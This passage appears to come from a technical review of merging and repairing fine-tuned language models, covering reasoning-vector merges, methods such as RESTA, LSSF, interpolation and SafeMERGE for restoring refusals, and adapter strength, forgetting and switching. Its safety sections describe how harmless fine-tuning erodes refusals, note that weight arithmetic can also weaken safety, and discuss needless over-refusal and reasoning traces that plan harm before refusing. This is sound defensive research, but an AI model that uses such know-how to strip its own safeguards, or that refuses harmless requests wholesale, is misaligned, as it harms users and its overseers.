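1. Run each model on sample data for its own task, and measure how sensitive its error is to each weight (the size of the gradient).
2. From the specialist's task vector, select the 5% of entries at the most sensitive weights.
3. From the reasoning vector, select the 5% at the least sensitive weights.
4. Remove any weight that is on both lists, and add the remaining entries of both vectors to the base model with λ = 1.

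Step 3 is unusual. Yang, Qian and colleagues argue that reasoning resides in weights with low sensitivity. As evidence, they added parts of the reasoning vector to the base model alone. The 7B model scored 83.2% on school mathematics when they added the least sensitive 10% of entries, but collapsed when they added the most sensitive ones. However, changes to insensitive weights are, almost by definition, the least likely to do damage, so the result might mainly show that the base model kept its own mathematical ability.

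ReasonAny restored nearly all of the reasoning model's score on school mathematics while keeping the specialist's safety, but recovered less than half of the gap on the competition problems. On MATH-500, a set of problems between these two in difficulty, it scored 69.4%, below the 74.0% of the safety model before any merge. Some of the comparisons may be unreliable. In a second experiment, Yang, Qian and colleagues replaced the safety model with a biomedical one, yet several scores match the first experiment's to two decimal places. Averaging gets 50.42 on school mathematics in both, and ReasonAny gets 69.40 on MATH-500 in both. Two different merges are unlikely to agree so exactly, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

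The collapse may have a simpler cause than the location of reasoning, because the two models descend from different bases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a great deal of extra pretraining on mathematics, while the safety model comes from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting the ordinary base gives a "reasoning vector" that also contains the weight changes from that extra pretraining. DARE failed in the same way on WizardCoder when Yu and colleagues subtracted Llama 2 instead of Code Llama.

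The 14B models allow a rough check, because DeepSeek's 14B distillation descends from the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B. Yang, Qian and colleagues report perplexity, a measure of how implausible a model's text is, for merges of both sizes. With DARE, perplexity was about 506,000 for the 7B merge and 6.3 for the 14B merge. With TIES, it was 2,420 and 6.8. Size could explain part of the difference, since larger models tolerate more thinning. But a mistaken ancestor for the 7B merge fits the figures well, and a model's ancestor is much easier to check than the sensitivity of several billion weights.

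## Restoring safe behaviour after specialisation

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but specialisation often weakens these refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) made 16 specialised models from four small ancestors, using data on mathematics, code, medicine, law and general instructions. Fifteen refused fewer harmful requests than their ancestors did. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code barely affected Qwen3 4B but cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. The subject of the data therefore doesn't reliably predict how much refusals will weaken, so each model needs to be tested.

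### Why harmless data weakens refusals

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning did about the same damage to safe behaviour whether it used the examples that conflicted most with the earlier safety training, those that conflicted least, or a random selection. This is evidence against a common explanation, that the damage comes from a few training examples that happen to push the weights against the safety training. The paper concludes that the model still represents harmful requests internally, but that changes in its late layers disrupt the route from that representation to a refusal.

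*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training erodes alignment. The first steps may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training error can bend later steps towards them. When three conditions hold, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. A short trial run could then look harmless even when the full run is not. The small losses after mathematics training suggest that the conditions are not equally strong for every kind of training.

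### What to measure

Anyone restoring safe behaviour to a specialised model needs to measure harmful answers, needless refusals and the specialised skill. If needless refusals aren't measured, a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B for safety on examples of plain refusals. With 256 examples, the model answered 48% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. With 2,048 examples, it answered 16%. When the examples gave reasons instead of refusals, it answered about 70% with either number of examples and still complied with very few harmful requests.

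A single set of harmful requests is not enough to test whether a model is safe. Seth and colleagues' medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set but 22.1% in another.

### RESTA: adding a safety vector

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the specialised model in the same way as a chat vector. The safety vector is the difference in weights between an aligned (safety-trained) model and an unaligned version of it, so it contains little besides the effects of safety training.

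The reasoning behind RESTA is that specialisation adds a useful change and removes some unknown amount c of the safety vector. The sum is then

θS + λτ_safe = θ0 + τ_skill + (λ − c)τ_safe

If λ equals c, the last term disappears and only the useful change remains. This relies on the strong assumption that all the damage lies along one direction.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: three of instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), one of code and one of school mathematics. They used λ = 0.5 throughout. In one version they also used DARE to drop 30% of the entries in the specialised task vector. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers to two sets of harmful questions, as judged by GPT-4.

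| | CatQA, adapter training | CatQA, full training | HarmfulQA, adapter training | HarmfulQA, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.6 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| With RESTA | 13.2 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| With RESTA and DARE | 12.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2.2 |

HarmfulQA is the fairer test, because CatQA is not fully independent of the safety vector. DARE made little difference. RESTA lowered scores on the specialised tasks by an average of 2.4% after adapter training and 0.5% after full training. It also worked across languages. On a Vietnamese version of CatQA, it cut the adapter-trained models' unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original Llama.

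Other groups have had less success with RESTA. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) applied it to eight public fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and raised their average safety score only from 50.9 to 56.7 out of 100. Needless refusals did not get worse, and general skill fell by half a point. A rival method, SafetyLock, improved safety almost as much, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 30.0 to 16.2.

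The same kind of arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety.

### LSSF: adding only part of the safety vector

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the changes in a safety vector produce refusals and others suppress general ability. To test this, they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training. Its refusal rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 87% to 98%, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only a low-rank part of the weight change from this training to the original model, the refusal rate was again 98%, and the instruction score was 81.9.

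LSSF extracts that part as follows:

1. Run 128 harmful requests, paired with safe refusals, through the aligned ancestor and record the outputs of each layer.
2. Find the main directions in which those outputs vary, and the strength σ of each.
3. Keep the r strongest directions, as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Project the safety vector onto them and add the result to the specialised model.

θ_new = θS + λPτ_safe, where P = UUᵀ

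The projection P discards any part of the safety vector that lies outside the chosen directions. (The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest ones.)

LSSF chooses r, the number of directions to keep, separately for each layer. It calculates −p_i log p_i for each direction, where p_i is direction i's share of the layer's total squared strength. It then adds directions, strongest first, until the sum of their values passes a set percentage of the sum for all directions. For example, if a layer has three directions with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first accounts for 31% of the full sum, the first two for 71%, and all three for 100%. A threshold of 50% therefore keeps two directions, and a threshold of 80% keeps all three. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate came close to 100% once the threshold passed 80%.

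The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on sorting news articles, sorting questions by topic, and answering medical questions. Medical skill is the overlap with reference answers, and "refusals" is the share of AdvBench requests refused.

| | News accuracy | Refusals | Question accuracy | Refusals | Medical overlap | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.86 | 4% | 0.63 | 4% | 0.53 | 11% |
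| RESTA | 0.69 | 51% | 0.25 | 33% | 0.27 | 91% |
| LSSF | 0.85 | 100% | 0.64 | 100% | 0.50 | 99% |

The gap between the two methods depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, RESTA matched LSSF's accuracy on the news task and refused 99% of the requests. The refusal rates before repair are unusually low because the fine-tuning data included some harmful examples. The experiment therefore tests a harder and slightly different problem than repair after harmless specialisation.

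The main results include no test of needless refusals, so a model that refuses everything on AdvBench might also refuse harmless requests. It is also uncertain how cleanly safety separates from ability in general. Seth and colleagues cite work that found no linear separation between weight changes that affect safety and those that affect ability.

### Interpolation without safety data

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) interpolate between the specialised model and the aligned model it was fine-tuned from. They fine-tuned three models with adapters on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use, with three random seeds for each task. They tried values of α, the specialised model's share, from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that gave the best task performance on held-out examples. A separate program classified answers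 to harmful requests as harmful or not.

Their medical version of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct shows how well this can work and how it can go wrong. Skill here means how closely the model's answers match those of real doctors, where 1 is a perfect match. HEx-PHI is a second set of harmful requests.

| | Medical skill | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ancestor | 0.524 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
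| Fine-tuned | 0.571 | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Linear blend | 0.574 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| SLERP blend | 0.579 | 5.8% | 24.3% |

Specialisation raised the model's harm score on HEx-PHI from 1.2 to 38.9. The linear blend lowered it to 4.1, removing 92% of the added harm, and the SLERP blend lowered it to 24.3, removing 39%. Both blends kept all of the gain in medical skill.

At the same α, SLERP and linear interpolation should give nearly the same model here, so the two blends probably differ mainly in α. Farn and colleagues chose α by skill alone, so they could end up with a value that left a quarter of the answers harmful. The extra 0.005 in medical skill does not justify 20 points more harm, so anyone using this method should plot both skill and harm against α before choosing.

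Interpolation also restored much of the model's lost ability to follow instructions. It restored safety less fully after training on other tasks. After reasoning training, the same LLaMA model gave harmful answers to 12.4% of HEx-PHI requests, and interpolation lowered this only to 6.4%. For the medical version of Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the rate from 12.4% to 11.1%, compared with 9.1% for the ancestor.

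### SafeMERGE: repairing selected layers

A single α treats every layer alike, including layers whose changes did no harm. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tests each layer and repairs only those that fail. The method is for models specialised with adapters, and it needs a second adapter, which the researchers trained on public examples of harmful requests with safe answers.

The test compares a layer's adapter update, ΔW, with the change that turned the pretrained model into the aligned ancestor:

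V = W_ancestor − W_pretrained

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

similarity = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

Multiplying by C keeps the part of the update that lies in the directions alignment training used, and removes the rest. If little disappears, the update still points the same way and the similarity is high. Layers below a threshold, usually about 0.7, get a blend of the two adapters:

ΔW_new = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold keep their specialised update. The best α was between 0.6 and 0.9, so a small share of the safety adapter was enough.

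Suppose alignment changed only the top left weight of a 2×2 layer, so V has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Multiplying an update with the rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) by C gives (4, 0) and (0, 0). The cosine similarity between the update and this product is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, so the layer passes the test. With an update whose rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6 and the layer fails.

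The test cannot distinguish an update that follows alignment from one that reverses it, because V appears twice in C and its sign cancels out. For example, an update of (−4, 0) and (0, 3) moves the first weight in the opposite direction from alignment, yet its similarity is again 0.8. The test catches only updates that lie outside the directions alignment used, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching updates that oppose the safety direction.

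Even so, the results are good. The table gives scores for two models fine-tuned on school mathematics, and the percentage of harmful answers each gave to a set of requests called DirectHarm.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Harmful answers | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ancestor | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
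| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Merged with the ancestor | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| Safety examples added to training | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

On Qwen, RESTA erased over 90% of the gain in mathematics. The row for merging with the ancestor is meant to represent Farn and colleagues' method, but the formula Djuhera and colleagues print for it adds half of the ancestor's weights to the specialised model instead of averaging the two. That comparison may therefore not be a fair test of interpolation.

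SafeMERGE changed 28 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama 2 and 29 in Llama 3.1. To test whether the choice of layers matters, Djuhera and colleagues also selected layers by how far they had moved. Llama 3.1's mathematics score then fell to 42.1, far below even the ancestor's, which is surprisingly bad for a blend of two working adapters. Repairing the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a more informative control.

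*TRACE* (2026) distinguishes repairs that add a safety patch, such as RESTA, from those that remove parts of the specialised update, such as SafeLoRA. SafeMERGE belongs partly to the second group because it uses SafeLoRA's layer test, but it blends in a safety adapter where SafeLoRA only projects the update. In the experiments above, SafeLoRA preserved mathematical ability almost as well as SafeMERGE but left harmful-answer rates of 15.1% on Llama and 19.4% on Qwen.

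### Which method suits which user

| What one holds | Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned ancestor, no safety data | Interpolation | Needs nothing else | The best α for skill may be unsafe |
| Neither, but someone else's safety vector for the same ancestor | RESTA | One addition | Large loss of skill on some models |
| The ancestor, a safety vector and about 128 harmful requests | LSSF | Kept nearly all of the skill in its tests | Unknown effect on needless refusals |
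| The ancestor, its pretrained version and a few hundred safety examples | SafeMERGE | Low harm and high skill in its tests | A layer test that ignores direction |

Interpolation is a sensible first method for users who have only the ancestor, which most people can get because most open ancestors are free to download. SafeMERGE's safety adapter takes some training, but its owner can reuse it for every model specialised from the same ancestor.

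People who still have the specialised training data can instead repeat the fine-tuning with safeguards. Seth and colleagues compared this with adding a safety vector. For the Llama 3.2 3B coding model, the vector raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0% in seconds, while retraining with safeguards reached 89.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which mathematics training had damaged mildly, the vector did slightly better, at 96.7% compared with 93.7%.

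### Reasoning models and agents

A restored model that can reason before answering needs safety testing with reasoning both off and on, because the same weights can behave differently in each mode. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in four sizes of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model, though the 8B difference could be due to chance.

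The reasoning trace needs checking too, since a model can work out a harmful plan there and then refuse in its answer. Missing answers can also make a model look safer than it is. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave no final answer to over a third of the harmful requests in one test. Counting those as safe would lower its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%, even though the model had not refused those requests.

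Latif and colleagues made VibeThinker safer through further training rather than weight arithmetic. They used only 30 different prompts, half of them harmless, and a penalty that pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while mathematics accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the penalty, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, so staying close to the original weights seems to help here as well.

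Merging a reasoning model with a related safety-trained model is harder. In Yang and colleagues' 14B ReasonAny experiments, a plain average of the two models' weights scored 50.6% on school mathematics, compared with 86.4% for the reasoning model. Their selective merge scored 85.4% and matched the safety model on a test of harmful requests. The 14B models should derive from the same base model, so the difference in base models that may have ruined some of the 7B merges does not explain the loss from averaging.

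Agents act through tools, so their actions can cause harm. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding data raised its success on one agent test by 33%. The same training also raised successful attacks by 28% and lowered refusals by 17% on a test of dangerous code. RESTA, LSSF, interpolation and SafeMERGE have mostly been tested on written requests and answers, so there is little evidence on whether they would repair an agent.

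### Is the original alignment back?

The main objection to all these results is that a model can regain its refusal score without regaining the judgement its safety training gave it. Seth and colleagues' case study of a lending assistant, in which they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and then repaired its weights, supports this objection.

| Percent | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
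|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests refused | 91.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| Unfair lending requests refused | 8.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Responses citing traits such as sex or religion | 66.7 | 95.8 | 91.7 |

The general refusal rate ended up above the original, but the model still used protected traits to justify decisions far more often than before. The lending percentages are all consistent with a test of 24 prompts, so the difference between 0.0% and 4.2% may be a single refusal. The gap between 66.7% and 91.7% is more convincing because it would be about six responses.

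A refusal rate above the ancestor's is a warning sign. SafeMERGE made Llama 3.1 safer than it was before specialisation, which is useful, but only by bringing in new safety training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) goes further and writes the ancestor's refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, into the specialised weights. This kind of repair could make a model refuse more without making it better at recognising what is harmful.

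Models can fail to recognise harmful requests even if they refuse every obvious one. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7B reasoning model. Both refused 100% of harmful requests stated directly, but were less reliable when they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

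There is also good evidence that some of the original alignment returns. *When Safety Routing Breaks* concludes that fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of harm in place. If so, a repair only has to reconnect that representation to refusals. RESTA's success in Vietnamese and on unfamiliar topics suggests that a safety vector encodes more than refusals to specific questions. Interpolation provides the strongest evidence because it uses no safety data. It reduced a medical model's rate of harmful answers from 30.1% to 0.3%, and the refusals can only have come from the ancestor's own training.

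Interpolation may therefore be more likely to restore the old behaviour, and added safety training more likely to teach new behaviour. Comparing the restored model with its ancestor request by request would test this. If the original alignment is back, the two should refuse the same harmful requests and answer the same harmless ones, including in the specialised field, where a general benchmark is least informative.

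## Attaching, removing and swapping adapters

Most of the repairs described so far produce a new set of weights. When the specialisation is a separate adapter, a simpler option is to turn it off for requests that don't need it. Whether the owner can still do this depends on what has happened to the adapter since training.

### Attached, turned down or folded in

While an adapter is attached, each adapted layer passes its input x through the frozen matrix W0 and through the adapter, then adds the results:

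output = W0x + c·sB(Ax)

Here c is a strength that the owner can change at any time. Training uses c = 1. Setting c to 0 turns the adapter off and restores the ancestor exactly. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the adapter, which has the same effect as interpolation.

The owner can also merge the adapter into the model by calculating W0 + sBA once and saving the sum as an ordinary matrix. The tutorial *merging lora weights* explains that the standard function for this replaces each adapted layer with an ordinary one and removes A and B from memory. A merged model runs a little faster because each layer has one path instead of two, but its file no longer shows how much of each weight came from the adapter.

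The four-weight model from the first section has the folded weights (3, 0, 2, 1). These are the ancestor (2, 1, 0, 3) plus the adapter (1, −1, 2, −2), but they could equally be (2, 0, 2, 1) plus (1, 0, 0, 0), which is also a rank-1 change. It is therefore impossible to tell from the folded weights alone which ancestor and adapter produced them. Subtracting the adapter recovers the ancestor, though anyone who already has a copy of the ancestor can use that instead.

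An adapter file is no use by itself. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that a saved adapter does not include the base model, and it works only with that model or, with a method such as LoRA-X, a close relative. But a company that publishes both a folded model and its adapter has in effect published the ancestor too. (Some developers train adapters to resist merging, a defence that a later section covers.)

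Subtracting a folded adapter restores the ancestor only approximately, because of rounding. Most models use 16-bit numbers, and the common bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant digits. A code comment in an adapter library, quoted in a GitHub discussion, describes converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits, adding the adapter and converting the sum back to 16 bits, which rounds it. Suppose a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003. The nearest bfloat16 values are 1 and 1.0078, so the folded weight is still 1 and the adapter's change is lost. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.9961 instead of returning the weight to 1. One such error is harmless, but errors could build up in a system that repeatedly folds and unfolds adapters. Keeping the adapter separate avoids the problem.

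### Turning an adapter down

Reducing an adapter's strength usually reduces forgetting, but not proportionally. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) varied the strength of trained adapters and measured the models' perplexity (lower is better) on encyclopedia text.

| Perplexity at strength c | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics adapter, rank 256 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
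| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction adapter, rank 16 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Halving the Llama adapter's strength modestly reduced the damage, while quadrupling it broke the model. The Qwen adapter did little harm at any strength.

Xie and Alanwar explain the difference by looking at the main directions of each weight matrix. A weak adapter leaves the ancestor's strongest directions roughly as they were. Above a critical strength, one of the ten strongest directions in the combined matrix is new and resembles none of the ancestor's. Earlier researchers called these new directions intruder dimensions and found that reducing their strength restored the model's original behaviour. The critical value of c for a layer is

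c* = k / (s·σ)

where σ is the strength of the strongest direction in BA, and k depends only on the ancestor's matrix. If k is 6 and s·σ is 4, an intruder appears at c = 1.5, so the adapter is safe in that layer at normal strength. If s·σ is 8, the critical value is 0.75, and turning the adapter down to 0.7 should remove the intruder.

The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using an adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers is about as accurate, but the median is known only after testing. Serious forgetting began at 0.8 to 2.3 times an adapter's median threshold. At normal strength, one Mistral adapter had intruders in 91% of its layers and a comparable OLMo 2 adapter had none, so a strength that suits one adapter may be wrong for another. Layers within an adapter also differ, and limiting the strength separately for each layer cut forgetting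 by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the adapter's own task.

*LARA* (2026) describes another type of adapter with a strength setting. As the strength rose, perplexity on encyclopedia text moved steadily from the base model's value to the trained model's. This doesn't show whether the settings in between are useful, and the paper doesn't claim that they are. Marincione and colleagues' animal-sound model did best with its adapter turned down, which is better evidence that reducing the strength can help. *LARA* also treats a LoRA adapter's strength as fixed once the adapter is applied, which is true only if the adapter has been merged into the model's weights.

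### Adapters can cause severe forgetting

Contrary to common belief, a model with an adapter attached can forget a great deal, even though the frozen original model forgets nothing. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), there was no forgetting when each image task had its own adapter, but when a single adapter learned the tasks one after another, forgetting was between 9% and 14%, depending on the adapter's rank.

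Adapters can cause much larger losses. In *HyperRepair*, a rank-64 adapter taught Qwen2.5-7B to detect hate speech from 4,000 examples, but with the adapter attached, the model's scores on one mathematics test and two programming tests fell to zero. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), adapters taught an 8B image-and-text model to find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs and medical scans, from ten labelled examples per subject. Rank 64 worked best, but it lowered the model's score on a test of questions about images by 35%. Rank 128 lowered that score by 56% and was slightly worse at finding objects.

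That paper's alternative is to learn one to three artificial prompt tokens, which matched the best adapter at finding objects and caused no forgetting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to adapters, because an adapter also does no harm on other tasks if someone turns it off. The tokens do no harm there presumably because other prompts don't include them.

Models trained with adapters often forget less than fully fine-tuned ones, partly because adapters leave much of the model unchanged. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the difference to the output layer, which adapters normally leave frozen. In one test, forgetting was 0.12 nats (a unit of prediction error) when that layer was frozen and 2.82 nats when it was trainable. Low rank also matters. A small model trained without an adapter, but with its output layer frozen, forgot far more than the same model trained with an adapter.

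*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found much the same with a smaller language model. Forgetting averaged 2.6% with adapters in all of its layers, and 3.1% when all 12 layers were frozen and only the rest of the model was trained. There were also sharp losses on single tasks that the averages don't show. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why some adapters cause more forgetting than others. Weakening regularisation, the penalty that keeps an adapter small, lets the adapter fit the new task better but increases forgetting, because the adapter becomes larger relative to the ancestor's weights.

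With careful settings, an adapter can add a skill with almost no loss of general ability. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event, using 200,000 headlines labelled by a larger model. Only five settings in a search of 432 training runs beat the frozen model on every measure, including three tests of general ability. Four of the five used a low learning rate, and four used a scale s of 0.25. Both choices slow down training, which is different from reducing the scale of a finished adapter.

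With one of the five settings, accuracy on the headlines rose from 77.3% to 80.7%. Scores also rose from 84.3% to 84.7% for following instructions and from 62.2% to 62.7% for general knowledge, but these gains are too small to mean much. The result is good evidence that forgetting is avoidable. But because Ashkboos and colleagues kept only settings that showed no loss, it doesn't show how much an adapter with ordinary settings forgets. Training on the larger model's reasoning as well as its labels did not help, and only two of the 30 combinations they tried that way beat the frozen model on every measure.

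### Three modes on one model

Turning adapters on and off lets one model do several jobs without carrying side effects from one to the next. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach using a frozen 9B model with two rank-16 adapters. With both off, it is an ordinary chat model. One adapter makes it choose between listed options, such as true and false. The other makes it rank the passages found by a search by how well they answer a question. Each adapter has a small extra output layer because these two modes return probabilities instead of text.

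Metinov and Arziev cycled through the three modes ten times, and each switch took 4 to 10 milliseconds. The chat mode gave the same text as the base model every time, though they checked only three prompts. In each of the other modes, the probabilities were bit-for-bit identical to those of a model loaded with only that mode's adapter. The system used about 17 gigabytes of memory, of which each specialised mode accounted for only about 0.1. Three separate models would have needed more than 45 gigabytes.

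The ranking adapter began as a copy of the decision adapter and had 39 more minutes of training on ranking. Afterwards, it answered 175 of 231 general decision questions correctly, compared with 184 for the original. A system that keeps both adapters can avoid this small loss by switching to the original for general decisions.

Switching an adapter on or off can also force the model to reread text. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and those results are different when an adapter is on. A model that ranks passages with an adapter on therefore has to read the best ones again in chat mode before it can answer. Metinov and Arziev also made a version in which the adapter is on only for the short question about each passage, so the stored results for the passages come from the base model and can be reused for the answer. On 100 questions, this cut the median time to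 answer from 181 to 138 milliseconds with nearly the same accuracy. People who need only a ranking may still prefer a small dedicated model, which in one comparison took 31 to 60 milliseconds per search, while the 9B model took more than 600.

Some hardware makes swapping adapters harder. The Neural Engine, a chip in over two billion Apple devices, runs compiled programs with the model's weights built in, so changing the weights normally means recompiling. This took about 4.2 seconds for a model with 110 million weights. *Orion*, an independent project by Kumaresan (2026), passes the adapter's matrices to the program as inputs, just as it does the text, so it can swap adapters without recompiling.

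### Agents that switch their own adapters

An agent often needs different skills at different points in a task. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, Ge (2026) gave a 35B Qwen model a tool for changing its own adapter mid-task.

Ge needed skills that the base model was sure to lack, and so invented two notations. Fauxjson is the data format JSON with its symbols swapped around, so that an opening bracket might mean what a comma normally means. Fauxthon is the programming language Python with its keywords and symbols swapped in the same way. In each task, the model first translated a data file into JSON or Fauxjson, then wrote a program in Python or Fauxthon to process the data, for example by sorting or counting it. The model passed a task only if the translation was correct and the program gave the right result on ten inputs. There were 50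 tasks for each of the four combinations of notations.

| Tasks passed, out of 50 | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Fauxjson adapter always on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fauxthon adapter always on | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
| One adapter trained on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic choice for each token | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
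| Specialists as separate agents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| Switching by file type | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Model chooses its adapter | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no adapters | 49 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 75 |

The adapter trained on both notations did best when Ge tested each skill separately, with 44 of 50 translations correct, compared with 23 for the Fauxjson adapter. But it passed none of the full tasks, because the model had lost its skill in ordinary Python and JSON and wrote Fauxthon programs that were grammatical but wrong. It scored only 3.7% on a standard programming test, while the model that chose its own adapter scored close to the base model.

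The model sometimes chose adapters better than Ge's file-type rule, which turned on the Fauxjson adapter only for Fauxjson files. The model also used that adapter when writing Python to process those files, and passed 37 of these tasks instead of 18. But when a task used both invented notations, it passed only four. Its results on the other combinations suggest that it should have passed about 22, so it probably chose badly when both adapters were relevant.

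Handing the work to separate specialist agents was less successful and sometimes used far more tokens. A typical failed attempt used about 37,000, compared with 800 when the model switched adapters itself.

Most of the improvement over the base model, 37 of the 52 extra tasks, comes from one combination in which the base model passed no tasks. Ge designed the tasks to require skills the base model lacked, so the total is weak evidence of the gain on ordinary work. The results also come from a single run with only two adapters, and a model might well choose less reliably among dozens.

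### HyperRepair

HyperRepair keeps the specialised adapter on all the time and adds a second, much smaller network that corrects the output when a prompt has nothing to do with the specialisation. A third network generates the corrections, so a newly specialised model needs no training of its own. *HyperRepair* gives the procedure for a new model:

1. Run 150 general prompts through the ancestor and the specialised model. No answers are necessary.
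2. At each layer, subtract the ancestor's internal activity from the specialised model's and average the difference over the prompts. The direction and size of these averages make up the activation fingerprint, a summary of what specialisation changed.
3. Give the fingerprint to the generating network. It starts from a standard side network and adjusts it to suit this model. The result has about 10 million weights, or 0.13% of the model's size.
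4. Attach the side network. For each prompt, it reads the activity in six of the model's layers and calculates a correction.
5. Multiply the correction by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt, and add it just before the output layer.

If h is the specialised model's final internal state, the last step is

h_repaired = h + g(prompt) × correction

The gate g should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for specialised ones. The software treats any value below 0.1 as zero, and the specialised model then answers exactly as it did before the repair. Steps 1 to 4 take less than a minute on one processor.

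The researchers trained adapters on 12 narrow tasks for each of two ancestors, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the generating network on nine of the tasks and tested it on repairing models from the other three. In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of their ancestors' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their specialised scores.

The six models behind the first figure already averaged about 82% of their ancestors' scores before the repair. By the recovery formula in the second section, HyperRepair recovered about 0.62 of the loss overall, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama. That is still better than the alternatives in the study, which did not include simple blending with the ancestor.

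The hate-speech model from earlier in this section shows how uneven the recovery can be.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Ancestor | With hate-speech adapter | After HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | | 68.3 | 67.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 39.3 | 0.0 | 37.2 |
| Programming, HumanEval | 56.1 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| Programming, MBPP | 63.8 | 0.0 | 50.6 |
| Science questions | 51.4 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
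| General knowledge | 71.8 | 67.4 | 65.7 |

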